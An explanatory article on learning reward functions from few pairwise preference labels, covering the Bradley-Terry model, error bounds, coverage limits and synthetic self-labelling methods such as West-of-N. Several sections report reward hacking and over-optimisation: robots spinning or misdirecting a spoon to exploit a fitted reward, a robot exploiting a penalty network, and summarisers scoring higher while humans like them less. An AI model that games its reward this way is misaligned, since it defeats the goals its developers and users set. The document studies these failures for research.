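# Learning a reward function from few labelled preference pairs, and the diversity problem in synthetic preference data

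## How a reward function is fitted from comparisons

In machine learning, a reward function scores each thing a system might produce or do, giving better results higher scores. A programmer can write one for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for a good summary or a graceful backflip, so researchers infer it from human judgements. They show a person two results, ask which is better, and look for a function whose scores agree with the answers. Developers of chat assistants use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human answers take time and money to collect, and many functions can agree with a small number of them. A common remedy is to add synthetic comparisons made by a model. How much these help depends on how far they differ from the human comparisons and from one another, and this is the diversity problem in synthetic preference data.

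### One comparison

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses posts from Reddit. In one, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. He and his date will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do there. His own one-line summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship and leaves out the cycling. A language model's summary includes the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. Suppose a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the model's. The post, the two summaries and her choice form a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The pair counts as labelled because a person made the choice. The label doesn't record how much better the preferred summary was, or why.

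In robot control, a situation replaces the prompt and stretches of behaviour replace the responses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred.

Comparisons give less information than scores, but people are bad at scoring. If a labeller gives one summary a 7 and the other a 5, anyone can work out which she prefers, but the scores can't be recovered from her preference alone. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which the average noise per answer was often significantly higher for scores than for comparisons. The paper recommends trying both on a few items whose true values are known, and using comparisons only if their noise is low enough.

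Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both methods with a simulated judge, which removes human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, fitting to comparisons still worked much better than fitting to the exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better, so the case for comparisons is empirical and depends on the task.

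### The Bradley-Terry model

People disagree about comparisons too. In the Reddit project the researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of the pairs they checked. A rule that the winner must always score above the loser would break down as soon as two people marked the same pair in opposite ways, so the usual approach treats each mark as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952, makes the chance depend on the two scores alone. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state it in its current form:

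P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻, given x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, r is the reward function, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

To fit r, one adjusts its parameters until the marks that people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all n preference pairs:

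loss for one pair = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Its effect is easiest to see in numbers (with natural logarithms):

| Score difference | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if the person picked it | Loss if the person picked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

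At a difference of 0, the function treats either response as equally likely to be preferred. Widening the difference to 1 in the right direction removes more than half of the loss, and at 3 hardly any loss remains. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair influences the parameters, also shrinks, from 0.50 at a difference of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. A pair that the function already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence, whereas the slope is 0.95 for a pair that it orders wrongly by a margin of 3.

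So one careless click on an obvious pair can seriously distort the fitted reward function. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single pair can add more than about 3 to the loss.

The Bradley-Terry model may also be false. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one score per response can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the loss then gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference frequencies. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each occurs in the data, so a pair that is never compared has no weight.

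### Only differences count

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so the data cannot fix a zero point. If both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 4 for the beach summary is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Researchers set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Changing the unit of the scale, for example by doubling every score, would change the predicted probabilities.

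Theory usually starts from the simplest kind of reward function, a weighted sum of features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who use this case to bound the error of the fit, write it as

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describe the response in its context and θ is a list of d weights. For language models the features typically come from a pretrained model with its last layer removed. The features stay frozen and the fitting changes only the weights.

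Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the two feature lists collapse into one:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = θ · z, with z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)

The list z is the difference vector of the pair, and it is all that a linear reward function can take from it. Suppose that three features described the two beach summaries: details kept, length in words, and whether the summary ends by asking for advice. If the preferred summary has the values (4, 26, 1) and the other has (2, 21, 1), the difference vector is (2, 5, 0). The zero means that this pair has no bearing on the third weight, however much the labeller may care about such endings. The other two entries raise a different problem. The winner kept more details and was also longer, and one mark cannot separate the two explanations. (The numbers are invented; features from a language model run to far more than three and rarely have such plain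 meanings.)

Working systems often depart from the linear case. Stiennon and colleagues put a linear layer on top of a language model and trained both together. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, kept the language model frozen but scored its features with a small nonlinear neural network. With a nonlinear reward function, the loss is the same, but a single difference vector no longer captures everything in a pair.

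### What the fitted reward is for

This kind of work involves two optimisations that are easy to confuse. Reward-function optimisation holds the preference pairs fixed and chooses the parameters of the reward function r. Policy optimisation holds r fixed and changes the policy, the model that produces the responses or actions, so that its output scores higher. Some systems alternate between the two, as Christiano and colleagues did, but the two use different data and fail in different ways.

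A fitted reward function can also improve results without further training. In best-of-N choice, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward function scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Researchers often test reward functions this way because it takes little compute and avoids the complications of training a policy. Tao and colleagues used each of their reward functions to choose among 16 responses, then measured the quality of the chosen ones with another reward model, fitted to larger and more varied data. A gain in that test is therefore only indirect evidence that people would find the chosen responses better.

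The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces responses, receives their scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on the quantity

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty keeps the summaries varied. It also keeps them similar to those on which people had passed judgement, where the scores are most trustworthy. The missing zero does no harm in either use, because adding a constant to every response to a prompt changes neither the top scorer nor the best policy.

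Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies against an earlier version of their reward function, varying how strongly they optimised each one, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Beyond a certain point, labellers liked them less even as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually high scores went with bad summaries. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong when they used only comparisons from the start of training. The reward function penalised losing points but did not reward winning them, and the agent sometimes played the same volley over and over. A reward function can fit its pairs well and still be a poor training target, because the policy produces responses unlike any in the pairs.

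### How few is few

In robot control, "few" means hundreds of comparisons or fewer. With 700 human comparisons per task on simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. They taught one robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while their Atari games took 5,500. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, allowed only 60 questions per task, and in most experiments a simulated judge answered them instead of a person. An answer to an either-or question carries at most one bit of information, so 60 answers carry at most 60 bits. Their standard reward network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers alone.

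The numbers for language models are larger. To study scarcity, Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from much bigger collections, and they also tried amounts from 100 to 50,000. Ordinary datasets have at least tens of thousands of pairs. The Reddit summaries come with 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and a widely used set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic has about 170,000. At that size, adding labels improves accuracy slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues gained only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on unseen pairs each time they doubled the data. Most methods for adding synthetic data are meant for projects with far fewer pairs, around 1,000.

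### Synthetic pairs and three responses to scarcity

A preference pair is synthetic if a model generated the responses, the preference label or both for use in training. Much of the vocabulary comes from self-training, an older technique that *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) applied to reward functions. The teacher is a model that judges responses no person has compared, and its labels are called pseudo-labels. It can be a model fitted to the labelled pairs or a general language model with suitable instructions. The student is the reward model trained on the synthetic pairs, usually together with the human ones. A selection rule determines which responses to pair, which to label as preferred and which pairs to keep. The simplest rule draws two responses from the policy and labels the one the teacher favours as preferred, while *West-of-N* draws many and pairs the best-scored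 with the worst-scored. Different selection rules can produce quite different training data, even with the same teacher and prompts.

Researchers have addressed the shortage of labels in three ways. Pace and colleagues let a model label its own pairs, which extends a small set of human judgements to prompts that no labeller has seen. Tao and colleagues generate new pairs from labelled ones by slightly changing the numerical representations of the responses, without writing any new text. Zhou and Biyik add no synthetic data, but track how uncertain the reward function still is and ask the human judge the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.

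## Why a few comparisons do not settle the reward function

A thousand preference pairs are less informative about what makes a good summary than they may appear, because each label is weak evidence. A flexible reward function can match every label in a small dataset without capturing anything about what people prefer. The remaining errors tend to lie where the dataset has no comparisons, so an ordinary test on held-out pairs from the same dataset misses them too. Policy optimisation then pushes the policy towards those errors.

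### What one mark is worth

Suppose that 70% of labellers would prefer summary A to summary B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the score difference is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. How well can a few marks pin that number down? The standard measure is Fisher information. Add up the information from independent observations, take one over the square root, and the result is roughly the standard error of the estimate. For one comparison, the information about the score difference is

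p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that A wins. In the proofs of Zhu and colleagues the same quantity appears as the curvature of the loss: where the loss is nearly flat, many values fit about equally well. It peaks at 1/4, for a pair on which people split evenly, and falls to 0.21 at p = 0.7 and to 0.05 at p = 0.95.

If ten labellers compare the two summaries and seven pick A, the total information is 2.1 and the standard error is 0.69, so the 95% interval for the score difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. A tie lies well inside that interval, and a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. If the observed share stays at 70%, the interval excludes a tie only with 26 or more labels. Even when the true share is 70%, though, the observed share will fall below that about half the time, so a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the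 preference needs roughly 50 labels for this one pair.

Projects with few labels usually collect one label per pair and rely on pairs with shared features to help estimate the same weights. This works only to the extent that the features overlap. In a linear reward function, the information that one label gives about the weights is p(1 − p) z zᵀ, where z is the difference vector, so the label informs the weights only along the direction of z. The label on the two beach summaries, for example, informs only the combination 2θ₁ + 5θ₂. So n pairs can inform at most n such combinations. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly represent a text by 4,096 features, so 1,000 pairs leave at least 3,096 independent combinations of the weights undetermined.

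### A perfect fit proves nothing

A linear reward function fits all the marks if θ · z is positive for every pair, with z always taken as preferred minus other. Reversing a mark reverses the sign of its z. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n pairs, and one can ask how many of them some choice of weights would fit. Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 with what is now called the function-counting theorem. If any d of the difference vectors are linearly independent (and all of them are, when there are fewer than d), the number is

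2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n up to d, this equals 2ⁿ, so the weights can fit every possible marking. At n = 2d they can fit exactly half. With ten features the shares look like this:

| Pairs | Share of all possible markings that ten weights can fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
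| 40 | 0.05% |

The first row holds because, when there are no more pairs than weights, the equations θ · z₁ = 1, θ · z₂ = −1 and so on have a solution whatever the signs on the right. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, someone could replace every human label with a coin flip and still fit all 1,000 labels.

If a weight vector θ orders every pair correctly, then 2θ does too, with twice the margins and a lower loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs. At a margin of 10, a pair adds less than 0.0001 to the loss, and the function predicts its label with near certainty even if the labeller's choice was close to a coin flip. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a limit on the length of the weight vector. In practice, people stop the fitting early or penalise large weights.

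Held-out pairs expose this failure, because a function fitted to random labels will get about half of them right. But they use up scarce labels. With 200 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Held-out pairs also normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps.

### Errors where nobody compared

Once n is well above d, the fit does start to settle. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is linear and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

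‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector, θ* the true one, and C a constant that depends on the range of the scores. Setting δ to 0.05 adds only 3 to d. With 10 features and 1,000 pairs the square root comes to 0.11. With 4,096 features it comes to 2.0, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 410,000 pairs. The constant is no small matter either. It contains a factor of about 22 if margins can reach 3, and about 400 if they can reach 6, because very lopsided comparisons carry so little information.

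The left-hand side of the bound measures an error vector v = θ̂ − θ* by the square root of the average of (v · z)² over the pairs in the dataset. This is the typical error in the predicted margin *on the pairs that people compared*, rather than the ordinary distance between the two lists of weights. An error at right angles to every observed z therefore counts as zero, however large it is. More data of the same kind will shrink the bound without reducing that error.

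Zhu and colleagues show how much this can cost with an example of four responses. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. (A third feature in the original is 0 for all four responses and only serves a convention about the sum of the weights.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
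| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons estimate the second weight accurately but give no information about the first. Only the comparison of B with C does that. C is better by 1 point, but under the Bradley-Terry model B still wins 27% of the time. When B wins, the fitted first weight is positive and as large as the limit on the weight vector's length allows. A and B then score higher than C and D, so a greedy policy, which picks the top-scoring response, picks one of the two worst, with a true reward at least 1 point below D's.

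The average loss is therefore at least 0.27 for any n. The published theorem gives a minimum of only 0.1, which is enough for the argument. More comparisons of A with B would not help, even though they would bring the error measured by the bound towards zero.

A method that Zhu and colleagues call pessimism avoids this problem with the same data. It keeps every weight vector within the error bound around the best fit, scores each response by the lowest reward that any of these vectors assigns to it, and picks the response with the highest score. With probability 1 − δ, the true weights are among the vectors kept, so a response's pessimistic score cannot exceed its true reward. A therefore scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1. C scores 0 under any weights. D's score depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well, so it rises towards 0.1 as n grows. The policy picks C at first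 and D once there are enough comparisons, and the guaranteed upper bound on its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism protects against bad choices in directions without data, but it cannot find good ones there. If the true first weight had been +1, A and B would both have been better than C and D by about one point, and a cautious policy would have avoided them for lack of evidence. Pessimism also has no direct implementation for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues see a rough substitute in the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which Stiennon and colleagues used for their summariser.

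The theory is weaker still for nonlinear reward functions. Zhu and colleagues derive an error bound for them, but it contains a term that depends on how strongly the function curves and does not vanish as the number of comparisons n grows. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a better proof could remove that term.

### What no method can recover

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any method can get from the same comparisons. For any method, there are problems in which its policy falls short of the best by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how far the features of the best policy lie outside what the comparisons cover. Pessimism reaches this limit up to a constant factor, so better coverage is the only way to do substantially better at a given n and d.

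Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, published in September 2026, work out what coverage costs in a setting where the data are numerical ratings of single responses. For every learning method, they construct a problem in which the expected shortfall is at least

(1/48) · [ √(κε) + R · √( κ log₂|F| / m ) ]

Here m is the number of ratings, R the range of the rewards, |F| the number of candidate reward functions, and ε the mean squared error of the best candidate. The coverage number κ depends on the policy that produced the data. If some candidate function gives its highest reward to a response that this policy generates only once in a hundred tries, κ is about 100.

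The right-hand term comes from a construction with many prompts, each with a common response and a rare one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Only ratings of the rare response help determine which, and the proof makes the gap in quality so small that the expected number of these ratings is not enough to tell. If the rare responses become ten times rarer, the same guarantee requires ten times as many ratings. The left-hand term does not contain m. It arises when no candidate function is right, and poor coverage magnifies the resulting error. The construction adds more such prompts as m grows, so it does not show that one fixed problem stays unsolvable however large m gets. The factor 1/48 makes the formula's values small for any real dataset, so the formula is useful for showing how the shortfall depends on κ.

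The same paper shows that a greedy policy loses at most 2√(κ − 1) times the typical error of the fitted scores, where κ has to cover every response that any candidate function might rank first. The bound has the same form for a pessimistic policy, but κ has to cover only the best policy. Suppose the typical error is 0.01, the best response turns up half the time in the data, and some candidate function favours a response that turns up once in a thousand. The greedy policy is then guaranteed to lose at most 0.63, and the pessimistic policy at most 0.02. But the pessimistic guarantee requires knowing how probable each response was under the old policy and how large the error is, and both are often unknown.

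These results are for ratings with a squared loss. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their comparison of the two kinds of fit also holds for Bradley-Terry marks. Marks probably wouldn't do better on coverage, since a mark carries less information than two ratings.

Ratings can also mislead, however. Another of their examples has two prompts and two types of response, rated from 0 to 1. One type is better by 0.125 at both prompts, but every response to the first prompt gets an extra 0.75. The better type appears mostly at the second prompt and the worse type mostly at the first, so the worse type has the higher average rating, 0.56 against 0.31. A reward function that ignores the prompt and is fitted to individual ratings prefers the worse type, and more data only makes this result more certain. Fitting the differences between responses to the same prompt cancels the extra 0.75 and gives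 the right order. Using comparisons instead of ratings is therefore not the problem with small preference datasets.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Choosing responses by score favours those that the reward function overrates, so its hidden errors can do more harm than they would if they rarely affected the policy's choices. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses of equal quality, and the reward function's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response will have an average error of about +1.8. With 1,000 responses, the average rises to about +3.2.

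Random errors like these mostly waste effort. If true quality also varies, the top-scoring candidate is still better than average, but by less than its score suggests. For quality to fall, the errors must correlate with something that optimisation can increase more than it can increase quality.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this under controlled conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their work is dated, with small networks and simulated robots, but it remains useful because they knew the true reward and could vary one thing at a time. They produced runs of varying quality by mixing different amounts of random action into an expert policy, then used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They fitted a neural network to 780, 7,140 or 52,326 such pairs, trained a robot on the fitted reward for a million steps,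 and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward. The tasks were reaching a point with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs (780 / 7,140 / 52,326 pairs) | Success of the trained robot (same order) | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 94% / 96% / 97% | 4% / 5% / 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89% / 96% / 98% | 6% / 44% / 60% | 99% |
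| Scratching | 87% / 92% / 93% | 0% / 0.3% / 1.3% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training runs, speed was very slightly correlated with reward, so the network had given it a small positive weight. This weight had little effect within the training data. But the arm can spin far faster than it did in any training run, which keeps adding reward, while the reward for approaching the target is limited because the distance can't fall below zero. The fitted reward gave the spinning policy 45 points and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4. The fault was therefore in the reward function rather than the learning algorithm.

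The feeding robot failed on a feature that was relevant to its task. Nearly all training runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving further along the front-to-back axis almost always meant moving closer to the mouth. The network learned to favour movement along the axis, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

In the reaching task, irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds made the results worse, almost in proportion to their number. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in reaching but not in feeding, where the misleading feature was also relevant. Noise in the preference labels did much damage even though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse robot behaviour than others with 98.5%. A larger network came closer to the true reward on the training runs but was further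 from it on the states that the trained robot visited.

More pairs clearly helped in feeding, but barely helped in the other two tasks. In a fourth task, in which a simulated cheetah has to run, the fitted reward was clearly wrong only when it was trained on 780 pairs. The true reward in that task depends on essentially one feature, forward speed, which the network received as an input. So these experiments don't show that more data never helps. The dataset was also much less varied than the number of pairs suggests. The 52,326 pairs are all the possible pairs among 324 runs, and for a linear reward function, the differences between those runs span at most 323 dimensions.

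Tien and colleagues used a penalty on large weights and early stopping throughout. They also tried a form of pessimism, adding a penalty for straying from the training runs, but the results got worse. The penalty relied on a second network trained to distinguish training behaviour from new behaviour, and the robot learned to exploit that network too. This preliminary test counts against one implementation of pessimism, not the principle itself.

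Language models show a similar pattern, called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw labellers' approval drop while predicted scores rose, and Gao and colleagues later found, in 2022, that the true reward first rises and then falls as policy optimisation continues. Zhu and colleagues link over-optimisation to their four-response example, in which the learned reward fits the available data very well but the greedy policy chooses a response with no data. The 2026 results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this, since the guarantee for a greedy policy weakens as the rarest response that any plausible reward function might favour becomes rarer. That guarantee is an upper limit on the loss and doesn't show that a given policy will reach it.

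### What good features and regularisation repair

Practitioners don't fit 4,096 free weights to 1,000 pairs without precautions, and they might well object that the argument so far addresses a method nobody uses. Pretrained features already encode much of what people care about, and most of their variation lies in a limited number of directions. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, suppresses the other directions. The effective dimension, which is the number of weights the data must determine, may therefore be far below d.

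The objection is largely right about random error. With a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, the effective dimension is the sum of s/(s + λ) over all directions, where s is the average squared size of the difference vectors along a direction. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data vary a lot along it, and nearly 0 if they hardly vary. The proof by Zhu and colleagues uses d, the number of directions, only as an upper limit on this sum.

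In an invented case with 1,000 pairs and 4,096 features, s is 1 in 50 directions, 0.001 in 950 and zero in the rest. With λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is about 55. Ignoring constants, the error bound falls from 2.0 to about 0.4, including the bias the penalty causes when the true weight vector has length 1. The weights stay finite, and the function can no longer confidently fit random labels. Comparing responses to the same prompt helps a little more, because features with the same value for every response, such as the question's topic, drop out of the difference vector.

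The quality of the features matters at least as much as the number of comparisons. Tien and colleagues gave a scratching robot's reward function one extra input, which recorded whether a proper scratch had taken place, and performance rose sharply. The network had not learned to detect proper scratches from positions and forces, even with more data and more capacity.

But a small effective dimension does not make up for gaps in coverage. If no comparison tests a feature, the penalty sets its weight to zero, which assumes without evidence that the feature doesn't matter. In the four-response example, a penalty on the squared weights would shrink the first weight after an unlucky comparison but leave it positive. However strong the penalty, A would still outscore D and B would still outscore C, so the greedy policy would pick A or B and lose at least a full point. If no chain of comparisons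 or shared features links two groups of responses, the scores of one group can also shift freely relative to the other's.

Learning a reward function from frozen features can still require a lot of data. Lee and colleagues fitted linear reward functions with a penalty to 3,072 features from a language model with 3 billion parameters, using ratings from three existing reward models in place of human ones. They had 800 training prompts and varied the number of rated responses per prompt from 2 to 512. Fitting differences between ratings has a theoretical advantage over fitting single ratings, but it gave reliably better choices for all three reward models only with at least 64 responses per prompt, or about 51,000 ratings in total. At 512 responses per prompt, fitting differences made the shortfall 10 to 24% smaller.

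Features that move together are the hardest case, because a penalty can favour the wrong weights even when the features are excellent. The preferred beach summary kept two more details and was five words longer. With that pair alone, a penalty on squared weights makes the weights proportional to the difference vector, so length gets two and a half times the weight of detail. This ratio is not evidence of what the labeller values, and it would change if someone counted length in characters. If longer summaries also keep more details in the other 999 pairs, those pairs will not correct it, and a policy trained on the result may learn to pad its summaries. Separating the effect of length from that of detail requires either the labeller's written reason or a pair in which the shorter summary keeps more details.

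## The case for letting a model label its own pairs

Responses are much easier to collect than human labels. A policy can write thousands of summaries overnight, and the computer that trains a robot stores every movement the robot makes. Researchers who favour self-labelling argue that a reward function fitted to a few human-labelled pairs already predicts preferences well for some pairs of these responses, and that its probabilities show which pairs those are. It is usually right when it gives one response a 95% chance of winning. Predictions of 55% are close to guesses, but those pairs can be thrown away because there are plenty of others.

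Suppose a teacher model assigns a probability of 55% to its chosen response in half of all pairs and 85% in the other half, and that these probabilities match how often it is right. It then labels 70% of all the pairs correctly, but 85% of those in the confident half. Keeping only that half gives much more accurate labels but takes some extra computing.

Pseudo-labels let the student train on far more prompts, and on responses that the policy itself generates, whereas human pairs often compare the output of other models. Any information the pseudo-labels contain about people's preferences comes from the teacher's own training data. Self-training of this kind goes back to 1965, and it had improved image recognition and machine translation before Pace and colleagues used it.

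### From 64 responses to one pair

The name *West-of-N* is a blend of "best" and "worst". The method has five steps, one of them optional.

1. Fit a teacher to the labelled pairs. Pace and colleagues used a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". It never scores a single response, so the Bradley-Terry model does not constrain it, and it can even represent circular preferences.
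2. For each prompt without a label, sample N responses from the policy. N was normally 64.
3. Pair the best response with the worst. Comparing all 64 with one another would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers ran a knockout tournament. After a first round of 32 random pairs, winners meet winners and losers meet losers until one of each remains, which takes 94 comparisons.
4. If desired, drop the pairs on which the teacher is least confident, or those whose responses the policy was least likely to write. Performance on validation data decides where the cut-off goes.
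5. Fit the student to human and synthetic pairs in equal parts. The student does score single responses, because best-of-N choice and reinforcement learning both need a score.

The third step already works as a confidence filter. With N = 2, the teacher must label the only pair available, but with N = 64 it labels only the pair with the highest confidence and leaves out every comparison between middling responses.

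### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues also prove that these labels are usually right if the teacher is good enough. Write p̂ for the teacher's probability that one response beats another and p* for the true probability. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, for any prompt and any pair of responses. As N grows, the sample comes to include everything the policy might write, so the chosen pair has the highest p̂ of all possible pairs. Now take any other pair for the same prompt:

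p*(chosen) ≥ p̂(chosen) − ε
p̂(chosen) ≥ p̂(other)
p̂(other) ≥ p*(other) − ε

The first and third lines restate the assumption about ε, and the second follows from how the pair was chosen. Together they give p*(chosen) ≥ p*(other) − 2ε. If practically everyone would agree on some pair for the prompt, p*(other) can be as high as 1, and the label on the chosen pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

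With ε = 0.05 the guarantee is 90%. With ε = 0.25 it is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, and a better proof could not raise it. Suppose everyone would judge one pair the same way, but people would split evenly on another. A teacher that is off by 0.25 could give 75% to both, and might then choose the second.

Errors of that size are normal when labels are few. A seven-to-three split among ten labellers is consistent with a true preference anywhere from 38% to 90%. The theorem also needs ε to hold for differences that no human pair covers, where nothing in the data limits the teacher's error. A teacher can be accurate on average and still fail this condition, and choosing the most confident of 2,016 possible pairs is likely to select one where it fails. Pace and colleagues recognised the risk, but they found that label quality kept rising up to N = 64, the largest value they tried.

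The other assumption, that every prompt has a near-certain pair, fails whenever the policy's responses are all similar. If the clearest pair for a prompt would split people 80 to 20, the guarantee is 0.8 − 2ε, which falls to 0.5, or chance, at ε = 0.15. All of this concerns the worst case, so labels from a poor teacher may still be mostly right, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Results on Reddit summaries

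The main experiment used an older type of language model with 11 billion parameters and half of the Reddit comparisons, about 32,000 human-labelled pairs. Posts from the other half served as prompts for synthetic pairs. In the table, accuracy is how often the reward function agreed with people on held-out pairs. For the win rate, the reward function picked the best of 64 summaries for each of 1,000 posts, and a separate judge model compared that summary with a single ordinary one from the same policy.

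| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus plain self-labelling (two responses per prompt) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-labelling was slightly harmful, which fits the view that a teacher's labels are useful only where it is confident. Best-and-worst pairs helped on both measures. But the 70.9% in the first row is the accuracy of a model that scores single responses, while the teacher, which takes both responses as input together, was 72.5% accurate. The student only matched its teacher on this measure, so some of the gain may come from training a scoring model to imitate a more accurate kind of model.

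The win rate rose more than the accuracy did. Pace and colleagues' explanation is that the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write the synthetic pairs than the human-labelled ones, so the student learned to rank the kind of text it would later have to rank. They also found that self-labelled pairs helped at least as much as the other half of the human labels. The judge behind the win rates was a small model fitted to held-out human pairs, and it agreed with people on only about 71% of unseen pairs. GPT-4, used as a second judge, also preferred the policy trained on the self-labelled data.

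These results don't show how well self-labelling works when labels are scarce, because the teacher had 32,000 human pairs, about thirty times as many as the projects for which self-labelling looks most attractive. The teacher's quality matters a great deal. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where the labels are noisier and the teacher was right only 66.9% of the time. The projects that most need pseudo-labels are therefore likely to get the least accurate ones, because they have few human labels for training a teacher.

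A teacher that does not depend on the project's own labels can avoid this problem. Pace and colleagues had a general language model, PaLM 2, label the first set of pairs, then used those to build best-and-worst pairs. This worked about as well as starting from human labels. The method can therefore be used without human pairs, provided that the general model's preferences resemble those of the people whose judgement the project wants.

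The optional filters brought further gains. Dropping the least confident pairs improved both accuracy and win rate. Dropping the least likely responses improved accuracy less, but improved the choice among 64 responses more. Stiennon and colleagues, however, had found that removing low-confidence human labels made the reward function worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differ because human data is expensive to replace once filtered out, and because a person's label on a close call is still evidence about what people prefer, whereas a teacher model's is mostly noise.

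### Robot control with a few hundred labels

Researchers in robot control have tried self-labelling with much smaller datasets. The main results date from 2022 to 2024, and most come from experiments that replace the human judge with a program that compares the true rewards of two clips and never makes a mistake.

While still fitting the reward function, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses it to label pairs of clips from the robot's stored experience, then trains it further on those labels. The method keeps a pseudo-label only if the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 for some tasks, which under the Bradley-Terry model means the clips' predicted rewards differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9. Many pairs fail this test, so each training step draws four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

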